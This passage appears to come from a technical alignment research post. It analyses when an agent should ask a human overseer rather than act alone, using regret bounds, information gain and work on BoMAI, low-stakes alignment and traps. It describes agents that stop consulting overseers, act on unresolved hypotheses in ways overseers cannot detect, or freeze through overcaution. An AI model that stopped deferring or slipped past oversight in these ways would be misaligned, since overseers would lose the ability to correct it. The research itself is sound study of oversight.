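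An example from Harrison and colleagues shows how learning can stop even though evidence arrives in every round. Either customers buy at price $x$ with probability $1.4 - 0.9x$, or they buy with probability $0.8 - 0.3x$. The best price is about 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. At a price of exactly 1, however, both formulas give a probability of one half, so a sale or a refusal at that price reveals nothing. Now suppose the seller gives the second formula a probability of 2/3 and wants to maximise revenue from the next customer only. The expected revenue is

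$$x\left[\tfrac{1}{3}(1.4 - 0.9x) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.8 - 0.3x)\right] = x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2,$$

which is highest at $x = 1$. The seller charges 1, learns nothing, still believes 2/3, and charges 1 again. This loses 8% of the best attainable revenue if the first formula is true and 6% if the second is.

A seller can get stuck without starting at exactly this belief. Harrison and colleagues proved that the seller's beliefs converge under any pricing policy, though not necessarily to the truth. Today's belief is always the average of tomorrow's possible beliefs and stays between 0 and 1, so it cannot keep swinging forever. A seller who considers only the next sale often ends up at the uninformative price, and McLennan had found cases in which an optimal seller who plans ahead also ends up there with positive probability. Two modified versions of the short-sighted policy avoid this problem, and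 their expected shortfall against a seller who knows the demand stays below a fixed amount however many customers arrive.

The result for optimal policies requires discounting. The Gittins index rule applies to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. It gives each option a score and picks the highest. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists as a myth the claim that this rule always leads to incomplete learning. According to the survey, incomplete learning occurs only with discounting, and Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted version of the rule leads to complete learning. Without discounting, the total loss from a permanent error has no limit, so another observation is eventually worth any fixed loss it requires.

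An agent that has to pay for evidence can stop learning more easily than the seller can. The seller sees sales at any price and stops learning only at one particular price, whereas the agent in the running example stops learning whenever it stops asking. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) has a continuous-time result of the same form for a risky option whose quality can be observed only with noise. Under its conditions, the agent never becomes certain in finite time, and it learns the truth in the limit if and only if it spends infinite time on the risky option.

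### What the agent expects to learn

An agent that has stopped asking may still be quite unsure. After a single "no", the short-sighted agent gives a 37% probability to the overseer wanting the action, and it passes forever. This is why michaelcohen's post focused on expected information gain rather than uncertainty. For an answer that takes the agent from history $h$ to history $h'$, the gain is

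$$\text{IG} = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid h') \ln \frac{p(\theta \mid h')}{p(\theta \mid h)},$$

and the agent averages this over the answers it expects. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the running example the first question has an expected gain of 0.164 nats. After a "yes", the next has 0.071.

After a "no", the second question has an expected information gain of 0.180, more than the first. But the agent that values only the current round pays for the first question and refuses the second, because the second is worth only 0.042 points to it. So expected information gain is necessary for caution but not sufficient, since an agent that expects to learn a lot may still not ask if the answer is unlikely to change what it does.

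The post adds that expected information gain along the agent's own path goes to zero "pretty fast", and cites a theorem for it. The gain goes to zero because the agent has a limited amount to learn. The entropy of the prior, $-\sum_\theta p(\theta) \ln p(\theta)$, measures how much information would settle the matter. For a prior of 0.7 it is 0.611 nats, and the expected gains from all answers cannot add up to more than that, however many the agent asks for. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this argument for an agent that is unsure which of infinitely many computable environments it is in. The agent's prior has finite entropy, so its probability of exploring tends to zero.

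Rohin Shah objected in the comments that the theorem describes only the limit, not how fast the agent approaches it. The post's author agreed, but believed that the expected gains over all rounds have a finite sum, which would make them shrink faster than $1/t$. The sum is finite if the prior has finite entropy and includes the truth, but it does not follow that the gains shrink faster than $1/t$ unless they shrink steadily. Suppose the agent expects to gain $1/k^2$ nats in round $2^k$ and nothing in between. The sum is about 1.64, but the gain in round $2^{20}$ is 0.0025, some 2,600 times larger than $1/t$. An agent can therefore go a very long time with nothing to learn and then meet a question that matters. A finite sum does guarantee that the average gain over the first $T$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by $T$.

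The phrase "along the agent's own path" means that the gain includes only what the agent expects to learn from its own future actions. An agent that will never ask again expects to gain nothing, even if one question to its overseer would be very informative. A low figure can therefore mean either that the agent has learned its overseer's values or that it has given up learning them. The post's author accepted that, by the time the gain is small, the agent would need "a pretty good grasp on the true utility function". He suggested that this might mean being able to identify the best policy from the evidence. Shah thought that too strict, since a household robot can clean well enough without finding the ideal schedule.

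### Asking in proportion to what an answer would teach

One remedy is to make the agent count what it would learn if it asked, whether or not it plans to. In Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, an agent called BoMAI works in episodes. In each one it either acts on its most probable model of the world or lets a human mentor choose all the actions. It hands over to the mentor with probability

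$$p_i = \min\{1, \eta\, \text{IG}_i\},$$

where $\text{IG}_i$ is the information it expects from an episode under the mentor and $\eta$ is a constant. The agent learns about the mentor's policy only in the episodes that the mentor controls.

The probability of asking still tends to zero. The agent hands over with probability $p_i$ and then expects to gain $\text{IG}_i$, which is at least $p_i/\eta$. So its expected gain from the episode, before it knows whether it will ask, is at least $p_i^2/\eta$. The total information it can gain is finite, so the expected sum of the $p_i^2$ is finite too. Therefore $p_i$ must tend to zero, but the agent may still go on asking forever. If $p_i$ were $1/i$, for example, the squares would add up to about 1.64, while the expected number of questions would keep growing, reaching about 14 in the first million episodes. The expected number of questions in $n$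 episodes grows no faster than the square root of $n$, so in the long run the agent acts on its own in almost every episode.

BoMAI's reward in the limit is at least as high as the mentor's. This guarantee requires the prior to give positive probability to both the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and an agent with enough hypotheses to ensure this is impossible to run in practice. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) uses a similar argument for an agent that may follow its mentor for several steps at a time. Roughly, once the agent has nothing left to learn from those steps, it also predicts their results correctly. Its predictions are accurate for what happens when the mentor chooses, but it may not know what would happen if it tried something the mentor never does.

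Rewarding the agent for learning does not keep it asking questions either. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a bonus to the agent's reward for the information it gains, and shows under mild assumptions that this bonus tends to zero as the agent learns. This helps an agent exploring a maze, because it stops wandering once it knows the maze. Earlier, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) built an agent that seeks only information and does not count noise as information. Such an agent would have no reason to ask an overseer who answers at random.

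### Acting on the average of what remains

When an agent expects to learn nothing more, it chooses the action with the highest average payoff over its remaining hypotheses. This can cause harm if those hypotheses still disagree about what to do.

An agent that sees its rewards has some protection. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers an agent that follows the best policy for one hypothesis at a time. Its expected information gain can fall to zero only if it expects the same rewards under every hypothesis, in which case its policy is optimal under all of them. The seller who charges 1 lacks this protection because that price is a compromise that isn't optimal under either demand formula. Charging 0.78 or 1.33 would have been informative.

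With unseen rewards the protection disappears. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives an example with two hypotheses that call for opposite actions and produce exactly the same observations. Nothing the agent does can tell them apart, although no action is irreversible. The agent can then replace the hidden reward with a "perceived effective reward", the reward it expects given what it has seen, without changing the expected utility of any policy. (Whether it would then let the overseer correct it is a separate problem, known as fully updated deference.)

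The overseer may find it hard to tell such an agent from one that knows their wishes, because an agent at 0.368 and an agent at 0.00004 both pass in every round without asking.

### What keeps the questions coming

All these arguments depend on the agent having a fixed and finite amount to learn. If relevant uncertainty arises at least as fast as the agent's questions resolve it, the agent keeps asking.

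New kinds of situation can keep the agent asking. Suppose that every 1,000 rounds the agent moves to a new kind of request, and that the overseer's wishes about earlier kinds reveal nothing about the new one. The agent then needs about 12 questions for each kind, so it asks in about 1.2% of its rounds forever. If each kind lasts twice as long as the one before, the share of rounds in which it asks falls to zero, although the questions never stop. If every round brings a new kind, even an agent that values only the current round asks every time, because its first question about any kind is worth 0.34.

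New situations alone do not keep an agent asking, however. Inq, an exploring agent that Cohen and colleagues described in 2019, is meant for environments that keep entering completely new states, such as a chatbot's conversations, which never return to the same point. Its exploration still dies out, because its prior favors environments that a short program can generate, and once it has learned the program it can predict the new states too. An agent with such a prior over human values would treat each new situation as another case of a rule it already knows. It would keep asking only if it believed that the overseer's wishes about new things do not follow from their wishes about old ones.

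Changing values have a similar effect. Suppose the overseer always answers truthfully, but in each round there is a 1% chance that their wish reverses. An agent that heard "yes" $t$ rounds ago believes with probability $(1 + 0.98^t)/2$ that the overseer still wants the action. If it values only the current round, it asks whenever this probability falls below 0.975, which happens after three rounds. After a "no" it waits six rounds, because a missed action does less harm than an unwanted one. The share of rounds in which it asks never falls below about one in six. The agent keeps asking only if its model allows for change; if it assumed fixed values, it would ask once and never again.

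An unlimited supply of hypotheses is the weakest of the three. Inq has infinitely many hypotheses but still runs out of things to learn, because nearly all the probability lies on a few of them and the entropy is finite. Even an agent that cannot finish learning may stop asking because of what it gives up to ask. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) discusses problems with infinitely many options, where no amount of trying can identify the best one. With discounting, an agent does better to settle for a good enough option than to keep searching.

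The agent would also keep asking questions for longer if the price of asking fell over time. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes BayesExp, an agent that starts a burst of exploration whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks towards zero. If the threshold were fixed and the prior had finite entropy, the bursts would eventually stop. A fixed price for the overseer's time has much the same effect on questions.

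## What regret bounds imply about asking and acting alone

The agent in the running example stops asking because its beliefs settle. A cruder argument, which only adds up losses, gives almost the same result for any learner, Bayesian or not.

### Counting questions and mistakes

Krueger and colleagues measure regret against an agent that takes the best action in every round and never pays for a question. Write $g_t$ for the gap in round $t$, which is the average reward of the best action minus the average reward of the action the agent takes. Write $N_n$ for the number of questions it asks in $n$ rounds. Their definition then splits into two sums:

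$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} g_t\right] + c\,\mathbb{E}[N_n].$$

No action beats the best one on average, so no gap is negative and neither sum can exceed the total. Now let $M_d$ be the number of rounds with a gap of at least $d$. Those rounds alone contribute at least $d M_d$ to the first sum, so

$$d\,\mathbb{E}[M_d] + c\,\mathbb{E}[N_n] \le \text{Regret}_n.$$

On average, then, the agent asks at most $\text{Regret}_n/c$ questions and makes at most $\text{Regret}_n/d$ mistakes of size $d$ or larger.

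Suppose an agent has a regret of 1,000 points after a million rounds, and each question adds 0.05 points to the regret while each unwanted action adds 2. On average, the agent asks at most 20,000 questions, or in 2% of the rounds, and takes at most 500 unwanted actions. It cannot reach both limits, since either one would account for the whole regret.

If regret is sublinear and the price is fixed, $\text{Regret}_n/(cn)$ tends to zero, and so does the expected share of rounds in which the agent asks. Every such agent is therefore autonomous in the long run, whether or not its designers intended that. An agent that asks in every round has a regret of at least $cn$, or 50,000 points over a million rounds, so its regret can't be sublinear.

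The converse does not hold, because an agent that never asks is autonomous from the first round and may still lose 2 points every round.

Most learners worth building probably have sublinear regret. In the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy, who works on the learning theory of alignment, claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm has Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior, though this is close to a definition of "reasonable". Bayesian regret is averaged over the prior, so it is a weak assurance for an overseer with unusual values. If it is 1,000 points over a million rounds and the prior gives the overseer's true values a probability of 0.001, the regret under those values can be as high as 1,000/0.001, or a million points, which is one point per round.

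### Where the count breaks down

The argument works only if the price of a question stays fixed as the number of rounds grows. Suppose the designers instead set the price at $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a run of $n$ rounds, or 0.001 points when $n$ is a million. An agent that asks in every round then pays $\sqrt{n}$ in total, or 1,000 points, so its regret is sublinear even though it never acts alone. The limit on the number of questions still holds, but it is now $\text{Regret}_n \times \sqrt{n}$. When regret is $\sqrt{n}$, that limit is $n$, which allows a question in every round.

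The choice of benchmark matters just as much. In the example of an overseer whose wish reverses with a 1% chance each round, the agent that values only the current round keeps asking in at least one round in six. Its regret is linear against a benchmark that always knows the current wish, because its questions alone add about 0.008 points of regret per round, but its regret is zero against a benchmark that follows the same asking policy. Low regret against a benchmark that loses points for its own questions therefore implies no limit on asking. An overseer who wants the agent to keep consulting people could use such a benchmark, but the questions the benchmark asks would then add no regret, whether or not they were useful.

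The count also fails when a question lets the agent do better than the benchmark. Suppose the overseer wants the action in 70% of rounds, with no pattern the agent could learn. The best fixed choice is to act every time, which earns 0.1 a round. An agent that asks every time, and so never acts alone, earns 0.65 a round after paying for its questions. Its regret against the fixed choice is therefore −0.55 a round.

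Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024) use this effect in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*. Their learner competes with the best fixed action in hindsight and may ask, a limited number of times, which action is best in the current round. That action can be better than the benchmark's, so some rounds have negative regret, and the gaps no longer add up as the count requires.

### A rule for a single round

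An overseer would also like to know whether the agent should ask right now. One answer compares the price with the most that any other action could gain. Let $C_t$ be the set of reward functions that the evidence has not yet excluded, and let $a$ be the action the agent would take without asking. The largest possible gain from switching to another action $a'$ is

$$B_t = \max_{\theta \in C_t}\,\max_{a'}\,\left[R_\theta(a') - R_\theta(a)\right].$$

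Even a perfect answer only lets the agent switch to the best action, so it raises this round's reward by at most $B_t$. If $B_t$ is below $c$, the agent can act alone without computing the value of information. If the answer would settle the same choice for the next 1,000 rounds, the agent has to compare $1{,}000\,B_t$ with $c$ instead. The rule errs towards asking because a real answer usually reveals less than a perfect one.

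The set $C_t$ has to be nearly certain to contain the truth. If it excludes the truth with probability $\delta$, and the largest gain outside it is $L$, the answer may be worth up to $B_t + \delta L$. A rare disaster that the agent has wrongly excluded can therefore matter as much here as in the off-switch game.

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use this quantity, which they call maximum regret, without a prior. Their agent knows only upper and lower limits for each reward. It picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, then asks the user questions of the form "is this reward at least $b$?", choosing ones that could reduce that regret.

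In the running example, suppose the agent knows only that the action's payoff lies between −2 and +1. It asks whether the payoff is at least −0.04. If the answer is "yes", acting can lose at most 0.04 compared with passing, which is less than the price of another question, so the agent acts alone. It doesn't need to know whether the payoff is 0 or 1. If the answer is "no", it passes, which is the best choice because acting would lose more than 0.04. An agent that maximised its worst-case payoff would pass even after a "yes", because acting might lose 0.04, and so it might forgo a whole point in every round.

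Maximum regret is harder to compute when the agent plans many steps ahead, because it must then compare whole policies. Regan and Boutilier treat the computation as a game. One program finds the policy that does best against a short list of rivals, each a reward function paired with its optimal policy. Another program finds the rival that beats this policy by the most and adds it to the list. The two programs alternate until no rival beats the policy by more than those already on the list. The search for rivals is slow because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action, so they also tried a quicker approximation, which worked well enough to choose questions.

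### Confidence intervals

Confidence intervals supply the set $C_t$ when the overseer's answers are noisy. Suppose that the overseer rates actions from 0 to 1 and that the errors are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $m$ ratings lies within

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the true average, except with probability $\delta$. With 1,000 ratings for each of two actions and $\delta = 0.001$, $w$ is about 0.062. If the averages are 0.70 and 0.50, the weaker action is at most 0.562 and the stronger at least 0.638, so the agent has nothing to gain by switching. If they are 0.60 and 0.58, the weaker action could still be better by 0.10. The agent needs about 3,100 ratings of each before that figure falls to 0.05.

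*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into an algorithm, SAGE, for an agent that meets a new situation in every round and can ask an expert who is sometimes wrong. SAGE fits a model to the expert's earlier answers and picks the action with the highest predicted score. It then computes how far any other model that fits those answers about as well could differ from this prediction in the current situation. The agent acts alone if the difference is too small to change the choice, and asks otherwise.

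Their bounds depend on the number of close calls, meaning rounds in which even the expert's true model favours one answer over the next by no more than some margin $\varepsilon$. Without close calls, and apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

$$\text{Regret} \lesssim \frac{\ln |F|}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{questions} \lesssim \frac{E \ln |F|}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $|F|$ is the number of candidate models, and $E$ is the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of situations in a row that can still surprise an agent that has predicted all the earlier ones fairly well. With 1,000 models and a margin of 0.2, the regret is about 35 however long the agent runs. The bound on questions is about 170 times $E$, and $E$ can be anything up to 999, so the bound ranges from 170 questions to more than 170,000. Low regret doesn't imply few questions here, because Sekhari and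 colleagues don't count questions in the regret. SAGE asks whenever the choice could change, even if the two actions are almost equally good, so an agent that loses reward by asking should stop sooner.

Real problems usually include some close calls. If situations arrive at random and the share with a margin below $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$, a variant of the algorithm has regret that grows as $n^{1/3}$ and asks a number of questions that grows as $n^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, that means a regret of about 100 and about 10,000 questions, again before constants and logarithms.

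The same paper gives a reason to ask people instead of just watching them. When the expert's behaviour is noisy, the number of recordings needed by an agent that only studies recordings may grow exponentially with the number of steps in the task. An agent that can ask about the situations it reaches avoids this exponential growth. The difference between the two agents is much smaller if the expert never errs.

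An agent can also use disagreement among candidates to decide when to ask, without an explicit interval. *Adaptive selective sampling for online prediction with experts* (2023) describes forecasters that weight several prediction rules and collect more labels when the rules disagree. They have the same worst-case guarantee as a forecaster that receives every label, but need fewer labels when one rule is clearly better than the others.

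### Asking first and then committing

A simple plan shows how many questions an agent needs if it cannot count on a clear difference between its actions. The agent asks $m$ questions at the start, picks the action that looks best and takes it for the rest of the $n$ rounds. Suppose that it can ask about any action, whichever one it takes, so that a question costs only its price. After $m$ noisy answers, its estimate of the difference between two actions is off by about $1/\sqrt{m}$. It may therefore commit to an action that is worse by about that much. Leaving out constants, the total loss is

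$$cm + \frac{n}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

More questions raise the first term and lower the second. Setting the derivative, $c - n/(2m^{3/2})$, to zero gives

$$m = \left(\frac{n}{2c}\right)^{2/3}.$$

At this point the second term is exactly twice the first, so the total is $3cm$, or about $1.9\,c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$.

| Rounds | Questions at c = 0.05 | Share of rounds | Total loss | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
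| 1 million | 46,400 | 4.6% | 7,000 | 0.0070 |
| 1 billion | 4.64 million | 0.46% | 696,000 | 0.0007 |

The number of questions grows without limit as the number of rounds increases, but the share of rounds in which the agent asks falls by a factor of ten whenever the number of rounds rises by a factor of a thousand. Raising the price reduces the number of questions less than proportionally. At ten times the price, the agent with a million rounds still asks 10,000 questions, and its total loss roughly doubles to 15,000.

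By the count at the beginning of this section, the agent could ask up to 7,000/0.05, or about 139,000, questions. It asks a third as many, so questions account for a third of its regret. The other two thirds come from committing to a slightly worse action.

The plan has the agent ask all its questions at the beginning. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) proved in *The Price of Knowledge* that, when rewards follow a fixed random pattern, an agent that minimises regret loses nothing by restricting itself to policies of this kind. An early answer helps in more rounds than a late one, so the agent has no reason to put off a useful question. The overseer therefore has a great deal of work at the start and then gets no questions at all, which is a stronger kind of autonomy than if the share of rounds with a question only tended to zero.

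### Why no agent can do much better

The rate of $n^{2/3}$ isn't a weakness of this plan. Suppose two actions differ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. An agent needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ noisy answers to tell which is better. If it asks that many, it pays $c/\varepsilon^2$. If it asks far fewer, it is often wrong and loses about $\varepsilon n$. The hardest case for the agent is the one where these are equal:

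$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon n \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon = \left(\frac{c}{n}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{loss} \approx c^{1/3} n^{2/3}.$$

At a price of 0.05 and a million rounds, the hardest difference is about 0.0037 and the loss is about 3,700 points, roughly half the simple plan's loss.

Researchers have proved versions of this limit for several kinds of question. *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) studies a forecaster who guesses the next element of a sequence and sees the true value only on request, with a cap on the number of requests instead of a price. Its matching upper and lower bounds show that, with $m$ requests, the best possible regret grows as $n/\sqrt{m}$. This is the second term of the formula above, so that term is supported by a proven result and not only by a rough guess about estimation error.

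Seldin and colleagues introduced a price for observations in 2014. Their learner can pay to see the reward of any action. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) credits them with matching regret bounds of order $n^{2/3}$. *Bandits with costly reward observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) was motivated by tasks such as content moderation, where a learning algorithm may have to pay a person for feedback. The learner in this paper can buy only the reward of the action it has just taken, as in the model of Krueger and colleagues. Tucker and colleagues proved that the learner's regret must grow at least as fast as $c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$ and gave an algorithm that matches this rate without adapting its questions to the answers.

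All these problems resemble partial monitoring, a general theory of games in which the feedback may not reveal the loss. If the learner sees its losses without paying, regret can usually be as low as $\sqrt{n}$, or about 1,000 after a million rounds. In some games, the learner must take a worse action or pay to learn anything useful, and the best possible regret is then $n^{2/3}$. Tsuchiya and Ito, in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024), use one method for several such problems and treat payment for observations much like forced exploration.

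Questions that name the best action are more powerful than questions about rewards.

| What the agent may ask | What it sees otherwise | Best possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| The true value after guessing, up to m times (Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues) | Nothing | n/√m |
| The reward of the action taken, at price c (Tucker and colleagues) | Nothing | c^(1/3) n^(2/3) |
| The best action before choosing, up to m times (Russo and colleagues) | Nothing | the smaller of n/√m and n²/m² |
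| The best action before choosing, up to m times (Russo and colleagues) | All rewards, after choosing | the smaller of √n and n/m |

In the last case, 10,000 questions in a million rounds cut the regret from about 1,000 to about 100, even though they directly affect only 1% of the rounds. Russo and colleagues explain this with two actions that each give a reward of 1 or 0, decided by a fair coin toss. No learner can predict the tosses, so it scores about half a point a round. By the end, one of the two actions will have scored more by chance, by an amount of order $\sqrt{n}$, and this excess is the learner's whole regret. Each question lets the learner pick a winner whenever there is one, which gains a quarter of a point on average, so a few thousand questions cancel the regret. If one action were better in nearly every round, the questions would gain little, but the learner would quickly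 find that action anyway.

When the learner sees nothing unless it asks, the advantage begins at about $n^{2/3}$ questions, or 10,000 in a million rounds. With 31,600 questions the regret is about 1,000, compared with 5,600 for ordinary questions about the true value. But Russo and colleagues do not charge for questions. If each one cost $c = 0.05$, the agent would choose the number of questions $m$ that minimises $cm + n^2/m^2$, which is about 34,000, for a total loss of about 2,600. The number of questions and the total loss both still grow as $n^{2/3}$, so better questions reduce the loss without changing its growth rate.

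Different kinds of situation multiply the work. In the model of Baudry and colleagues the agent sees a description of the situation before it chooses among $K$ actions. Their lower bound uses $d$ kinds of situation that reveal nothing about one another. Each arises in about $n/d$ rounds and is a separate problem with a regret of order $(cK)^{1/3}(n/d)^{2/3}$. Adding up all $d$ of them gives

$$d\,(cK)^{1/3}\left(\frac{n}{d}\right)^{2/3} = (cKd)^{1/3}\,n^{2/3}.$$

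If the number of kinds grows in proportion to the number of rounds, this bound becomes linear in $n$. No agent can then have sublinear regret, so the argument for long-run autonomy doesn't apply. The extreme case is the agent from the last section that meets a new kind of request in every round and asks every time.

The bound also implies that the price of asking stops mattering below about $\sqrt{Kd/n}$, where the ordinary difficulty of learning outweighs it. For two actions, one kind of situation and a million rounds, this threshold is 0.0014, far below the price of 0.05 in the running example.

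### Why a clear preference needs few questions

The agent in the running example needed only about 20 questions for a million rounds, compared with 46,400 here, because the better choice in that example was always better by at least a full point. The larger number allows for cases where the best action is better by only a few thousandths of a point.

As in the sequential test of the last section, the number of answers the agent needs grows only with $\ln n$. If the best action beats the others by a fixed gap $g$, the agent needs about $\ln n / g^2$ answers. Baudry and colleagues adapt an argument by Lai and Robbins to show that, up to constant factors, no agent can use fewer and still do well whichever action is best. In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent loses only $g$ each time it tries a worse action, so it loses about $\ln n / g$ in total while learning. An agent that pays $c$ for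 every answer loses about $c \ln n / g^2$, because the price doesn't shrink with the gap.

| Gap between the actions | Questions needed in a million rounds | Their price at c = 0.05 | Loss from choosing wrongly every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 3 | 500,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,400 | 70 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 138,000 | 6,900 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 13.8 million | 690,000 | 1,000 |

When the gap between the two actions is 0.1 points per round, the agent should clearly ask. At 0.001, finding the better action would take more questions than there are rounds, so the agent does better to pick either one and never ask. An overseer wouldn't notice so small a difference in one round either, so it is sensible for the agent to stop asking. Gaps of around 0.01 and a little less are the hardest to handle, because both asking and guessing add a lot of regret.

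The agent does not know the gap in advance, but it can learn it from the answers. Baudry and colleagues give two algorithms that do this. Both set the chance of asking by weighing the price of asking against the harm done by noisy estimates. As an algorithm concentrates on one action, noise does less harm, so the algorithm asks less often. If the rewards follow a fixed pattern, regret grows only as $\ln n$ for one algorithm and as a power of $\ln n$ for the other. If an adversary chooses the rewards, both algorithms still keep regret to roughly $n^{2/3}$.

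The algorithm with the slower growth has a serious weakness because its bound grows with the inverse square of the probability of the rarest kind of situation. If one kind of request arises once in a thousand rounds, this factor is a million. Baudry and colleagues suspect that better analysis could remove this factor, and the bound for their other algorithm doesn't contain it. For now, the guarantee is weakest in rare situations, where an overseer would most want the agent to ask. Both algorithms also need exact knowledge of how often each situation arises, which nobody has for the requests people make of an assistant.

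### What a bound leaves open

A regret bound limits an agent's total loss but does not determine when the losses occur or how large each one is. For example, an agent with a regret of 7,000 over a million rounds may have taken 3,500 unwanted actions that each lost 2 points. Those actions could be scattered through the run or could be its last 3,500. The bound does not distinguish these cases, but the difference would matter a good deal to an overseer who had stopped checking before those last actions.

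An agent's good record gives less assurance about its future actions than it seems to. Suppose a theorem caps the total loss at 7,000 and the agent has lost 5,000 so far. The theorem doesn't rule out that its next 1,000 actions will all be unwanted. In principle, the designers could test the agent until its losses reached the cap, so that it could lose nothing more after testing. But they would have to know the exact cap, which they rarely do, and find every kind of mistake the agent could make.

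Most of these bounds also concern an average over possible runs. An agent with an expected regret of 7,000 could have a 0.7% chance of losing a point in every one of a million rounds and a 99.3% chance of losing none. Some theorems, such as those for SAGE, instead give bounds that hold with high probability, and the designers can choose how small the chance of exceeding the bound should be.

For some jobs, good average performance is enough. If an agent inspects other systems for faults and misses 10% of them, its overseers can repeat the inspection, but they cannot assume that the misses are independent. If the regret bound still allows 1,000 failures, they need 1,001 inspections to guarantee that at least one succeeds. Those inspections may be a small fraction of the work over a long enough run.

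The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made this restriction explicit. In *Low stakes alignment* he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the average over a long period matters. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that a single decision can make to expected utility, provided that the system behaves well ever after. Let $k$ be the number of decisions the system makes before its designers can retrain it on what has happened. Christiano's goal is a total utility within about

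$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{n}$$

of what an aligned system would achieve.

If a decision can make a difference of 3 points, as in the running example, and retraining takes ten rounds, the shortfall over a million rounds is about 30,000 points. That is 3% of the million points that an overseer who always wants the action could gain. If one decision could lose 100,000 points, the same formula would give a billion, which is too large to guarantee anything. Under the definition of $\rho$, every later consequence counts toward the decision that caused it, so ten years of damage from a one-second action counts in full.

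Regret theorems usually assume, without much comment, that losses are bounded. Baudry and colleagues require every loss to lie between −1 and 1, and Russo and colleagues require losses between 0 and 1. Rescaling all the losses can fit a disaster as bad as a thousand ordinary mistakes into these ranges, but the bound, measured in ordinary mistakes, then becomes much larger. The theorems therefore assume that no disaster is large, rather than prove that the agent avoids disasters.

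Christiano's argument is partly informal. He derives the bound for stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method, when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minimum where training could get stuck). The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, but he expects something similar to hold for them, at least in comparison with the best model that training could find, and said he would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise. He also assumes at first that the designers can compute how good each decision was, which is what an agent has to ask its overseer about.

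Low stakes do not make a situation safe, either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. Things could still go badly wrong if people did not understand what the AI systems were doing, because each step would look harmless. The overseer's answers would each be slightly wrong, so the agent could have almost no regret measured by those answers while the overseer's real losses added up.

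His argument depends on new data arriving throughout. When circumstances change, a system may behave badly for a while, but its designers keep retraining it, and the mistakes stop before they add up to much. An agent that learns only by asking gets no new data once it stops. If it follows the plan of 46,400 questions and the overseer's wishes change in round 50,000, it will take the wrong action for the remaining 950,000 rounds. The bound for that plan doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the rewards never change. Only the overseer could correct the agent, by noticing the mistake and stepping in without being asked.

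## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

An agent that has taken the wrong action for 950,000 rounds can still change course once the overseer notices, but some mistakes cannot be undone. If an assistant deletes the only copy of an archive, handling invitations well for the next ten years will not make up for the loss. Researchers call a state a trap if an agent that enters it can never recover the reward it loses by doing so.

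Traps rule out ordinary regret guarantees even in tiny problems. In an example from Kosoy's 2019 paper, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, an agent earns 1 point each round as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it earns 0 forever. A second environment is the same with a and b swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in, and cannot ask, has to choose blindly in the first round. If it takes a with probability $q$, it expects to lose about $(1-q)n$ points over $n$ rounds in the first environment and about $qn$ in the second. At least one of these losses is $n/2$ or more, so no agent has sublinear regret in both environments.

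Most regret theorems avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that there are no traps, or that the environment resets after each attempt. Their algorithms learn by trying actions, so they would eventually enter a trap if there were one. Suppose an agent picks one of three actions at random in 1% of rounds, and one of the three leads to a trap. Its chance of entering the trap is 1 in 300 in each round, and 96% over 1,000 rounds.

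*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves a general version. An agent that approaches optimal behaviour in every environment of a broad class has to try everything infinitely often, so every conceivable event either happens eventually or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which the paper counts as incapacitated. The theorem excludes environments where the agent can expect near-maximal rewards forever, since it could reasonably stop exploring there.

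An agent that weighs risks with a prior does not have to try everything. If a trap would lose it a million points and asking deducts 0.05 points, it asks before an action it would otherwise take, unless the chance of a trap is below one in twenty million. This is sensible if the prior is sound. But with nobody to ask, the same agent may fall into what Kosoy calls "Bayesian paranoia" and refuse every untried action forever because any of them could be a trap.

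### Learning from an advisor's choices

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can let an advisor act for it in any round. The agent sees which action the advisor takes but never sees a reward. Kosoy writes $t$ for the planning horizon, roughly the number of future rounds that matter to the agent, and measures the agent's losses as a fraction of the maximum total reward it could get.

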